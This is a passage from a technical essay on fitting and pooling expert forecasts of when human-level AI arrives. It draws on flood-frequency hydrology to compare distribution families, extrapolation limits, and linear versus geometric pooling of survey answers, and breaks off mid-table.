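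More flexible curves have the same limit. *Evaluation of the Dual Gamma Generalized Extreme Value distribution for flood events* (Gruss, Willems and colleagues, 2025) compared a four-parameter extension of the GEV with three-parameter families at 678 Polish gauges. The extension fitted most samples best. When the researchers held back part of the data to test for overfitting, both the GEV and its extension beat simpler one- and two-parameter curves. But the records covered 30 to 70 years, so the held-back floods were about as extreme as the rest. Gruss and colleagues warn that extra parameters can increase the error in extrapolation.

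*Goodness of fit, identifiability and extrapolation* (2024) states that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a flood model.

Choosing the best-fitting distribution can also make estimates jump. *Quantile Mixture and Probability Mixture Models in a Multi-Model Approach* (2020) analyzes summer floods on the Biała Tarnowska, a river in southern Poland, starting with the years 1951 to 1975 and adding one year at a time up to 2016. At each step, the researchers fitted five families of distributions, including the gamma, Weibull and lognormal, and kept the one with the best score. Nearly every family passed two standard tests of fit at every step. During the 1990s, the best score moved from a lighter-tailed family to a heavier-tailed one, and the estimated 100-year flood nearly doubled. Similarly, in the AI example, entering 15 instead of 20 for a respondent's 50% date changed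 the best-fitting family.

### How hydrologists responded

Some countries settled the choice through official guidance. According to the US Geological Survey, a federal bulletin recommended the *log-Pearson III* family in 1967. It is a gamma curve with a movable starting point, fitted to the logarithms of the flows. *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the current edition of the US guidelines, keeps it. Europe has no common standard. Germany, France, Italy and Spain use the GEV, Finland and Greece use the Gumbel, and the United Kingdom uses the generalized logistic. According to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's review, countries often choose by tradition.

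Prescribing a distribution family means that two engineers with the same data get the same answer, but it does nothing to make that answer right. Kidson and Richards suspect that a family's official status serves partly to give "the semblance of objectivity" and protection from lawsuits, and they describe the result for individual rivers as "one size fits nobody".

Prescribing the distribution family doesn't remove the uncertainty about the tail either. The log-Pearson III curve has a third parameter, the skew of the logarithms, and the curve puts an upper limit on floods if the skew is negative but not if it is positive. A few decades of floods give a poor estimate of the skew, so England and colleagues combine the estimate from the gauge with one from the surrounding region.

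Hydrologists get more data mainly by borrowing it from other rivers and earlier times. They pool gauges on similar rivers, search newspapers and town records for old floods, and look for the sediment that ancient floods left behind. They can also use years without a reported flood. If people living by a river since 1860 would have noticed any flow above some level, and nobody reported one, the analyst can add those years to the record as years below that level. Van der Spuy and du Plessis stress a weakness of pooling in South Africa, where widespread storms cause most severe floods. One storm can set the record at many gauges at once, so fifty gauges may provide far fewer than fifty independent records.

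England and colleagues also try to stop small floods from shaping the estimate of large ones. Orestimba Creek in California had no flow at all in 12 of 82 years, while the floods that matter there run from about 5,000 to 15,000 cubic feet per second. Fitting a three-parameter curve to the driest years also changes its shape at the top, which England and colleagues call an artifact of the formula. They use a statistical test to find unusually low values, then record those values only as "below the threshold". The fit still accounts for the number of low years, but their exact sizes no longer affect the upper tail.

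The Work Group treats 500 years as the accepted limit for extrapolation, though it doesn't promise that a 500-year estimate is accurate. Its document includes a question from a trailer park owner who followed the official method and found that a recent flood was a 5,320-year flood. He wanted the flood agency to certify that his park stood above the 6,000-year level, but the agency would say only that the flood was more than twice the size of the 100-year flood. The Work Group sides with the agency. It advises extrapolating only when necessary and only as far as needed, looking for independent evidence, and not relying much on the result. If a design depends on a very uncertain extreme flood, it suggests considering a different design that would fail less catastrophically.

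### Averaging over families

An analyst who can't identify the right family can use several and average them. The Polish researchers weight each family by

wᵢ = exp(−δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−δⱼ/2)

where δᵢ is the gap between that family's score and the best score, on a scale called the Akaike information criterion. For families with the same number of parameters, the weight depends on how probable the observed floods are under each fitted curve. On the Biała Tarnowska, this average changed much less from year to year than the single best fit did.

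Hydrologists have compared two ways of averaging flood estimates from different distribution families. *Mean magnitude* averages the families' flood sizes at each return period, and *mean frequency* averages their probabilities at each flood size. In a test with one pair of families, the two methods agreed closely for probabilities from about 0.1 to 0.9. Further up the tail, their results differed by up to 4% for winter floods and 14% for summer floods.

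The gap between averaging sizes and averaging probabilities can be larger when the families differ more. With equal weights on the Gumbel and power-law curves for the invented river, averaging sizes gives a 100-year flood of 286 and averaging probabilities gives 282. For the 10,000-year flood, averaging sizes gives 746, the midpoint of 440 and 1,053, while averaging probabilities gives 876. At a flow that large the Gumbel probability is practically zero, so the average is half the power-law probability, and the averaged curve's 10,000-year flood is the power law's 5,000-year flood. When probabilities are averaged, the heaviest-tailed candidate always determines the far tail.

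Including uncertainty about which distribution family is right therefore tends to raise estimates of extreme events. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) reaches this conclusion for storm surges. It treats four models as equally likely initially, then weights each by the probability that model gives to the observed data.

The weights are less informative than the formula suggests. In the Polish test, the winter weights were 0.499 and 0.501, so the data barely favored either family. The estimate then depends on which families the analyst chose. The Polish researchers point out that a list of heavy-tailed families will give higher estimates than light-tailed ones that fit the bulk of the data equally well.

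### What carries over to AI forecasts

A river produces a new annual maximum every year, and that maximum doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. HLMI will arrive at most once, and an ESPAI respondent gives three numbers, all of them judgments, so the likelihood weights that hydrologists use for averaging have no real counterpart. Surveying more people doesn't provide one, because it only adds opinions about the same event. Respondents' errors may also be correlated, as flood records from gauges under the same storm are, because many respondents read the same papers and use the same systems.

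Extreme-value theory also transfers poorly to AI forecasts. The Weibull argument relies on the theory's version for minimums, but the argument requires more independent attempts than AI development offers and covers only the early tail. No similar theorem describes how long HLMI might take if every known approach fails.

AI forecasters have one advantage over hydrologists, who can't look up the size of a river's 1,000-year flood: an analyst can ask respondents what they think about year 100. Even a vague answer is evidence about the respondent's beliefs, which the fitted curve is supposed to represent.

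The practice of keeping the far end of the data from shaping the tail of interest also works well for AI forecasts. In the earlier Weibull example, a later 90% date doubled the chance of HLMI within one year. An analyst who wants only the early tail can fit a Weibull to the 10% and 50% dates of 5 and 20 years, which gives a 1.2% chance whatever the 90% date is. The analyst wouldn't use this curve to forecast the next century, where it would be a poor guide.

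With 50 years of data, the largest flood on record corresponds to a yearly chance of about 2%, and the accepted limit for extrapolation, the 500-year flood, corresponds to 0.2%, a tenfold step. A roughly equivalent limit for AI surveys would allow extrapolation from a respondent's 10% answer down to 1%. The gamma and Weibull curves for the median triple reach 1% about one year after the survey. Published figures for the chance of HLMI within six months would go beyond that limit, and so would the chance of a wait of more than 200 years. Survey answers are weaker grounds for extrapolation than flood records, so even a tenfold step is generous.

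Averaging over distribution families is still useful, within limits. With equal weights, the gamma, Weibull and lognormal chances of HLMI within one year (0.9%, 1.2% and 0.11%) average to about 0.7%. The average chance of a wait beyond 200 years is about 1 in 1,250, and nearly all of it comes from the lognormal. But the equal weights are the analyst's own opinion, and adding a log-logistic curve would raise the 200-year figure several times over. An analyst should therefore publish the separate results along with the average.

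Prescribing one family of distributions has some value in a repeated survey. AI Impacts has fitted gamma curves in successive rounds, so a change in the combined forecast comes from different answers or a different sample, not a new formula. This is a good reason to keep the gamma for comparing 2022 with 2023, but it does not show that the gamma's tail is accurate.

The Work Group's advice about design may be the most useful for people who act on these forecasts. For the 5-year and 50-year answers, the chance of HLMI within two years is 1.1% under the lognormal and 3.0% under the Weibull. If a government's emergency plan would be the same at both figures, the choice of family doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, fitting the same three answers more carefully won't help, and the government needs evidence from elsewhere or a plan that costs less if the probability is wrong.

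## Averaging probabilities

ESPAI averages its respondents' probabilities at each date, so the one respondent whose distribution has the heaviest tail dominates the tail of the average. The same thing happens when hydrologists average the probabilities from several families of flood curves, except that the heaviest tail then comes from a family of curves rather than a person.

### The linear pool and its tails

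The average is called the *linear pool*:

F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ is person i's CDF and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. ESPAI gives everyone the same weight. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, call this kind of weighted average the most common way to combine several experts' probabilities, and credit it to a 1961 paper by Stone.

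Survival functions average the same way, so S(t) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t). No term is negative, so the pool's chance of a wait longer than t is at least wᵢ Sᵢ(t) for every person i. Far enough out, the heaviest individual tail is much larger than all the others, so the pool's tail is close to that tail times that person's weight.

Similarly, in the early tail, F(t) is at least wᵢ Fᵢ(t). The earlier Weibull and lognormal curves both gave 10% by year 5 and 90% by year 50. If one person uses the Weibull and nine use the lognormal, the pooled probability of arrival within six months is about 0.05%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the Weibull.

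Two experts with constant hazard rates show both effects. Expert A has a median of 10 years, which means a hazard of ln 2/10, or 0.069 a year. Expert B has a median of 60 years and a hazard of 0.012 a year. Each gets a weight of one half, so the pool is

F(t) = 1 − ½(2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/60))

| | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 years | 60 years | 21.7 years |
| Within 2 years | 12.9% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
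| Beyond 200 years | about 1 in a million | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| 99% date | year 66 | year 399 | year 339 |

Expert A gives a 78% chance of arrival by year 21.7 and expert B gives 22%, which average to 50%. The averaged forecast puts a 5.0% chance on arrival after 200 years, and nearly all of that comes from B. A supplies most of the chance of arrival within 2 years, but B's share isn't negligible, because A's hazard is six times B's and so its probability of arrival near time zero is only about six times as high.

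Halving B's weight has little effect on the far dates. The probability B assigns to still waiting halves every 60 years, so the pool reaches 99% only 60 years before B alone would. Even if 99 people share A's view and only one shares B's, the pooled chance of a wait beyond 200 years is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times A's figure.

An analyst who finds that unreasonable can drop the highest and lowest probabilities at each date before averaging. In the group of 100, this removes the one late forecast and brings the chance back to about one in a million, but the analyst is then assuming that the lone dissenter is wrong.

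### Why the pool is wide

The pool's spread includes the experts' disagreement as well as their own uncertainty. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which studies surveys of economic forecasters, splits the variance of the averaged distribution into two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

In the example, the experts' mean waiting times are 14.4 and 86.6 years. The variances of their two distributions average about 3,850, and the difference between the means adds about 1,300, a quarter of the total variance.

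The effect is stronger when the experts are confident. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) average two normal curves with means of −0.15 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.1. The averaged curve has two humps and a standard deviation of 0.18.

Whether the extra width is a fault depends on how good the experts are. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%. But the odds are 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time. The pool is underconfident because averaging ignores the new information in the second clue.

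If both forecasters had seen the same clue, the right forecast would have been 80%. Survey respondents who read the same papers have partly overlapping evidence, so their pooled forecast is probably less underconfident than one from people with independent evidence.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves a general result of this kind: no weighted average with only positive weights meets its standard for combining ideal forecasts. It adds that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, and that those people need to combine are typically too narrow or about right. If they are too narrow, the width that averaging adds helps to correct them.

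A standard way to correct a pool that is too wide is to pass the pooled probability through the CDF of a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, control how much the pool narrows or widens. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes this method for waiting times. With α = β = 1, nothing changes. With α = β = 2, a pooled probability x becomes 3x² − 2x³. In the two-expert example, this leaves the median at 21.7 years but lowers the chance of arrival within 2 years from 7.6% to 1.7% and the chance of a wait beyond 200 years from 5.0% to 0.7%.

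Weather forecasters can estimate α and β from past forecasts and outcomes. There are no outcomes for HLMI, so the analyst would have to guess both values, which change the tails several-fold.

### The case for the linear pool

The linear pool treats A and B as equally likely to be right, so drawing a date from it is the same as tossing a coin to choose one of them and then drawing from that expert's curve. Any expected loss or gain under the pool is therefore the average of the values under A's and B's forecasts. For example, a government that would lose $100 billion if HLMI arrived within 2 years has an expected loss of $12.9 billion under A's forecast, $2.3 billion under B's and $7.6 billion under the pool.

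The pool's hazard falls over time, as it does for any average over constant rates. If 50 years pass without the milestone, the chance that B was right rises from 50% to 95%, and the pool's hazard falls from 0.040 to 0.015 a year.

No single person can force the pool to zero. If B gave arrival within 2 years a 0% chance, the pool would still give 6.5%, whereas averaging on a logarithmic scale would give zero. This matters for ESPAI because many of its answers are 0%.

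Averaging also beats picking an expert at random, by a common scoring rule in which lower scores are better. The rule squares the gap between a forecast curve and a curve that jumps from 0% to 100% on the date the milestone arrives, then adds up the squares over all dates. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves, for a class of rules that includes this one, that the experts' average score equals the pool's score plus a term for their disagreement. In the example that term is 6.4 years, so the pool's score is 6.4 years lower than the experts' average no matter when the milestone arrives. Taylor and Meng prove a similar guarantee for other ways of averaging, so the guarantee doesn't favor the linear pool over them. Squaring also gives small probabilities little influence, as it did in curve fitting, so the score is a weak test of the tails.

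ESPAI's pooled forecast averages over the two question formats as well as over people. Grace and colleagues, who ran the first round, averaged over both formats because research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away using only the fixed-probabilities answers and 34 years away using only the fixed-years answers, according to the later paper by Grace and colleagues. Some of the pooled forecast's width therefore comes from the question format.

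Other AI surveys have used medians. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined their fitted curves with a median. Adamczewski uses the median probability at each date in his headline results, although he has very low confidence that it is better than the mean, which he calls a reasonable option. His median curves start below the mean curves and later overtake them, so they put less probability in both tails. Suppose two people hold A's view and one holds B's. The median curve is then A's, which gives a one-in-a-million chance of a wait beyond 200 years, while the linear pool gives 3.3%. The median gives the minority view no weight, however strong the reasons for it.

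### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better forecasters than others. Cooke's Classical Model, the protocol that spreads probability evenly between an expert's quantiles, sets the weights using *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for these questions as well as for the quantities of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

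Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, set out the scoring. An accurate expert's true answers should fall below the 5% quantile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95% quantile 5% of the time. With n questions, let sⱼ be the share of true answers that fell in interval j, and pⱼ the share expected. The analyst calculates

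2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

and uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often an accurate expert would do at least this badly. That probability is the expert's *statistical accuracy*. Suppose there are ten questions:

| True answers in each interval, lowest to highest | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | about 0.0001 |

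The second score, *informativeness*, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, rescaled so that all weights add up to 1. The weights depend mostly on accuracy, which varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness varies far less. The analyst can give zero weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and can choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

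The result is still a linear pool, so the tail rule still holds:

| Weight on expert A | Median | Within 2 years | Beyond 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.3 years | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 21.7 years | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 51.4 years | 3.4% | 8.9% |

The calibration questions show that many experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. Rongen and colleagues describe overconfidence as the prevailing bias.

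These differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to see how much variation luck alone would produce. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

Analysts can rarely check the quantities they care about, so to test whether weighting improves forecasts, they split the calibration questions, set the weights on one part and test the combined forecast on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights and averaged over every possible split. Measured by the product of accuracy and informativeness, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and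 colleagues extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, so these results give little sign that an equally weighted pool of real experts is badly underconfident. The check is coarse, though, because a study with ten questions leaves only two for each test.

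The evidence is even weaker for tail probabilities. The accuracy score depends only on which interval the true answer fell in, so an answer just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one ten times larger. A better score therefore can't show whether the pooled forecast should give a 5% or a 0.5% chance of a wait longer than 200 years.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, the analysts calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it swung between zero and 100% depending on which three questions were left out. If the weights on A and B swung that much, the chance of a wait beyond 200 years would jump between one in a million and 9.9%.

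### Calibration questions for AI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried something similar in their 2018 survey. They asked four questions about events that could happen within about three years, including the arrival of highly automated cars and, at two of the conferences, whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. They could not yet evaluate all four when they wrote up the results, so they instead flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered any question with 0% or 100%, because they thought nobody should be certain about the future. The results were inconclusive.

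Four questions are too few to judge an expert's reliability, even once every answer is known. An expert whose 80% ranges are exactly right will still miss two or more out of four about 18% of the time. An overconfident expert whose 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time will miss at most one about 31% of the time. Each person in ESPAI's 2023 survey was also asked about only four of its 39 tasks, so the survey can't show how reliable individual experts are. Grace and colleagues had hoped in the first round that near-term milestones would show this.

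One problem with writing more questions is that AI results tend to move together. The accuracy score assumes that the true answers are independent, but one strong new model can beat expectations on many benchmarks at once. For example, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3, an OpenAI model, scored 24% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2024, above the median forecast for the end of 2025. With ten benchmark questions, everyone who had expected fast progress would have looked skilled, whether their expectations came from insight or temperament, and the weights would have shifted the whole forecast earlier.

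Questions that resolve soon may also test the wrong skill. Predicting next year's benchmark scores requires knowing current models and the pace of recent releases, while predicting when machines will do every job requires judging how long that pace can last and which obstacles remain. A forecaster could be good at the first and poor at the second, and it would take decades to find out.

Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for existing but unpublished measurements. For AI, these might include a laboratory's internal test results or the cost of a training run. That would avoid the wait, but finding good questions still takes someone who knows the subject well. They also advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to many experts and hoping for enough replies. ESPAI works this way and has no scores to tell its respondents apart, which is partly why it weights them equally.

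## Averaging on a logarithmic scale

In the linear pool, expert B's heavy tail dominates expert A's thin one, so A's near-certainty that the wait won't exceed 200 years has little effect. An analyst who wants it to have more effect can average the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 0.1% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 1%. For example, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) combines forecasts of 0.1% and 50% this way and gets about 3%, compared with about 25% for their plain average.

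Statisticians call the result a *geometric pool*. It has a single form for a yes-or-no question, but for a date the analyst can pool either the odds or the densities, and the two methods give different forecasts.

### Pooling odds and pooling densities

The odds form works one date at a time. The analyst converts each person's probability of arrival by time t into odds, Oᵢ(t), and multiplies them together, using the weights as powers:

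O(t) = Π Oᵢ(t)^wᵢ and F(t) = O(t)/(1 + O(t))

With equal weights and n people, O(t) is the geometric mean of the individual odds, which is the nth root of their product. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and then exponentiating gives the same answer.

The density form works on whole curves. It multiplies the densities, then divides by the total area so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

f(t) = Π fᵢ(t)^wᵢ / ∫ Π fᵢ(u)^wᵢ du

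Experts A and B from the previous section have medians of 10 and 60 years. By year 2, their odds are 0.149 and 0.023. The square root of the product is 0.059, which corresponds to a probability of 5.6%. In the density form, the normalized geometric mean of two constant-hazard curves is another constant-hazard curve. Its hazard is the average of theirs, 0.040 a year, which gives a median of 17.1 years.

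| | Linear pool | Geometric pool of odds | Geometric pool of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 21.7 years | 21.7 years | 17.1 years |
| Within 2 years | 7.6% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Beyond 200 years | 5.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 99% date | year 339 | year 117 | year 114 |

Both geometric pools give about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a wait beyond 200 years. That is roughly 300 times A's figure and 1/300 of B's, so it is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

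The early tails differ because the odds near time zero are roughly the hazard multiplied by the time. The odds form therefore gives the geometric mean of the two hazards, 0.028 a year, while the density form gives their ordinary average, which is also the linear pool's hazard at the start.

The gap between 5.6% and 7.8% also shows a general weakness of geometric pooling, which is that the result depends on whether we pool before or after adding up probabilities. The chance of arrival within 2 years is the sum of the chances for each day. The density form pools the experts' forecasts at each moment and then adds up the results, while the odds form adds up each expert's chances and then pools the totals. The linear pool gives 7.6% in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) calls this property coherent marginalization and says that linear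 pooling has it but logarithmic pooling doesn't.

The density form has two more consequences for the tails. First, *Combining probability distributions* (2015) notes that it works only if the product can be rescaled to 100%. A curve that ends at year 54.5 and one that starts at year 60 have a product of zero everywhere, so they cannot be pooled this way. Second, if the logarithm of every expert's density is a straight line or bends downward, the same is true of the pool. *LLM-Prior* (2025) counts this as a reason to prefer the method, but it also has a drawback for timelines, because a density of that shape never has a falling hazard. Gamma and Weibull curves with a shape parameter of 1 or more are examples. However much the experts disagree, a long wait is never evidence in a pool of such curves that the milestone is hard.

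### How the fitted family takes over

Suppose three experts give a 10% chance of HLMI by some early date. The fourth expert's answers are all for much later dates, so their probability for the early date comes from a fitted curve. That probability is one in a billion with one family of distributions and one in a thousand with another.

If three experts' odds are 1 to 9 and the fourth's are one in a billion, the product of the four is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Its fourth root is 0.0011, so the geometric pool gives a probability of 0.11%. If the fourth expert's odds are one in a thousand, it gives 3.3%. The linear pool gives about 7.5% in both cases. The fourth expert's odds depend on a choice between formulas that none of the four experts made, and that choice changes the geometric pool thirtyfold but barely affects the linear pool.

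Such gaps occur with ordinary answers. If someone answers 50 years for a 10% chance of arrival and 200 years for a 90% chance, the lognormal curve through those points gives about a 1 in 750 million chance of arrival by year 4, while the Weibull curve gives about 1 in 2,600. The lognormal gives a much smaller chance because its early tail shrinks faster than any power of time as time approaches zero.

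Multiplying one person's odds by c multiplies the pooled odds of n people by c^(1/n). With 1,714 people, a millionfold change in one person's odds moves the pooled odds by less than 1%. But a survey team fits the same family to everyone, so a larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of that choice. If a quarter of the 1,714 people had a curve like the fourth expert's and the rest said 10%, the pool would again be 0.11% or 3.3%, depending on the family.

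### Zeros, ones and caps in the survey data

The geometric pool also lets any forecaster veto an outcome, because a single 0% makes the product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool, but its agents use the veto to block outcomes they detest, whereas a forecaster who enters 0% is usually rounding down a small probability.

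Adamczewski considered using the geometric mean of odds for the 2023 ESPAI data but couldn't apply it directly, because at nearly every year many of the fitted curves had values that a computer can't distinguish from 0 or 1. This is partly due to computer arithmetic. Ordinary software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so it can represent probabilities closer to 0 than to 1. An analyst could avoid this rounding by storing the survival function as well.

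A more basic obstacle is that many respondents typed exactly 0% or 100%. The geometric mean of odds is undefined when some forecasts are 0% and others are 100%. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, return 50% in that case by convention, so one person at each extreme would make the result 50% even if a thousand others gave answers in between. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that a program that returns 50% there is applying a convention, not the pooling rule.

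If the analyst replaces the zeros with a small number, the result depends heavily on which number they choose. Suppose half of a group answers 0%, as at least half of the fixed-years respondents did for FAOL within 10 years, and the other half answers 10%. Pooling the odds gives 2.3% if the analyst replaces 0% with 0.5%, but 0.3% if they replace it with 0.01%. The linear pool stays between 5.0% and 5.3%.

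Adamczewski also tried capping, which replaces every probability beyond some limit with the limit. He found that the choice of limit "massively affects the results" and judged the method unsuitable for a headline figure. In the four-expert example, where the fourth expert's forecast is one in a billion, a floor of 0.1% gives an average of 3.3%, a floor of 1% gives 5.8% and a floor of 10% gives 10%.

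When forecasts were capped at odds of about 1 to 10, the geometric pool of the ESPAI curves roughly resembled the linear pool. Adamczewski takes this to show how much the linear pool ignores, since it behaves as if nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%. He finds that odd for a survey that explicitly asked for 10% and 90% dates. The comparison was informal, and the resemblance can hold only in the middle of the curve, because the capped pool has no tails. It starts at 10% on the day of the survey and never rises above 90%.

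### The case for log odds

The most intuitive argument is that an extreme forecast contains information. In Adamczewski's example, if one person says 1% and another says 10%, the linear pool is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the linear pool only falls to 5.05%, even though that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric pool of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski finds this appealing in theory, but only if people mean their extreme forecasts literally, and he suspects that many people are overconfident.

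*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the argument more precise. In Bayesian reasoning, a person's log odds equal their starting log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and one finds evidence of 4 to 1 while the other finds evidence of 16 to 1. Their geometric pool is 8 to 1, the odds a person with the same starting point would reach if their evidence had the average strength of the two on the log scale.

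Random error is another reason to average on a logarithmic scale, an argument that Peng and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Baron and others. If someone's considered view is 1%, but the odds they write down are equally likely to be five times too high or five times too low, their answer will be either 4.8% or 0.2%. The average of those probabilities is 2.5%, but the average on the log scale is 1%.

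The formal argument for geometric pooling is based on *external Bayesianity*. When everyone agrees on what new evidence implies, updating each expert's forecast and then pooling should give the same result as pooling first and then updating. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), any rule that meets this requirement, and whose value at each point depends only on the point and the experts' densities there, is a geometric pool of densities with weights that add up to 1.

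Suppose ten years pass without the milestone. Experts A and B both assume constant hazards, so the probabilities they assign to the milestone arriving in the next two years are still 12.9% and 2.3%.

| Chance in years 11 and 12, if nothing has happened by year 10 | Update each expert, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool of densities | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Geometric pool of odds | 5.6% | 6.2% |
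| Linear pool | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging odds on a logarithmic scale is externally Bayesian when the evidence bears on a single yes-or-no event, but pooling the odds separately at each date doesn't preserve this property for a whole curve. An analyst who averages the odds of timeline curves therefore can't justify the method by external Bayesianity.

The linear pool's answer depends on the order only because the analyst kept the weights equal, although a long wait is evidence for B. If B's weight rises from 50% to 64% to reflect the ten quiet years, the pool gives 6.1% in either order. The density form is consistent because it holds the weights fixed, but its annual hazard is still 0.040 after fifty years without the milestone. That seems a defect for timelines, where the main new evidence will be years of waiting.

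*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no pooling formula can have both external Bayesianity and coherent marginalization. It also reports that some statisticians reject both requirements, because a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

### The case for averaging probabilities

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the linear pool is right whenever one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which. The probability of an event is then the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by how likely each expert is to be right, as with the coin toss between A and B.

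The post also gives an example in which the pooled probabilities don't add up to 100%. In terms of dates, suppose HLMI must arrive in the next 20 years, in the 20 years after that, or later. Each of three experts gives a different one of these periods 50% and the other two 25% each. The periods are symmetric, so each should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, which leaves 2.6% unassigned. If the analyst instead pools the odds of arrival by year 20 and by year 40, and subtracts, the middle period gets 35%. The density form avoids this particular problem because rescaling gives each period a third.

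An extreme probability needn't reflect strong evidence, either. Suppose two people forecast 20 coin flips. One treats the coin as fair and gives every sequence a chance of about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second person claims to know something unusual, although the first person's probability for that sequence is far more extreme.

The post's last point concerns decisions. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a chance of 1% or 3%, and another gives it 0.01% or one in a billion. A planner should care mainly about whether the first expert says 1% or 3%. In the linear pool, that change triples the result, and the second expert's choice barely affects it. In the geometric pool of odds, the same change raises the pooled odds by a factor of 1.75, while the second expert's choice changes them by a factor of about 300.

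Readers of the post disagreed. One asked about a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives a 1% chance, which would make the ticket a very good buy. Another replied that the same numbers could come from a question where the tenth person had looked up the answer, and that nobody can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone.

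A third commenter simulated an event whose probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each expert reports the probability at one random moment, and nobody knows how late that moment was. Extreme forecasts tend to come later, when more news has arrived, and averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities over a wide range of settings. The post's author first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection.

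Tammet and colleagues set out conditions under which each rule is exactly right. Averaging probabilities is correct when each forecast describes one of several alternative cases, only one of which applies. Geometric pooling is correct when the sources repeat the same evidence, or when their evidence is independent but each source doubles the log odds that its evidence justifies. For example, two forecasters who each hold independent evidence of 4 to 1 should together reach 16 to 1. If each reports 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, their geometric pool is also 16 to 1.

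If calibrated forecasters have independent evidence, as in the earlier example of two people who both say 80%, the analyst should multiply the strengths of the evidence. That requires knowing the probability they all started from, and nobody knows the right one for HLMI within two years. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the starting probability matters. Two experts' forecasts of 25% should combine to 10% if both experts started from 50%, and to 50% if they started from 10%.

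ESPAI respondents don't fit neatly into any of these cases. They share much of their evidence, which favours the geometric pool, but they also seem to hold conflicting views of how AI will develop, which favours the linear pool. For the tails, the source of the extreme numbers decides the choice. The case for averaging log odds assumes that someone who gives a probability of one in a billion has good reason to, but in the early tail of a fitted distribution, such a number usually comes from the distribution's formula rather than from the respondent.

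### Tests on resolved questions

One comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and later see how they did. Each question typically had about 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better, and the weighted versions give recent forecasts more influence.

| Pooling rule | Squared-error score, weighted | Log score, weighted | Squared-error score, unweighted | Log score, unweighted |
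|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
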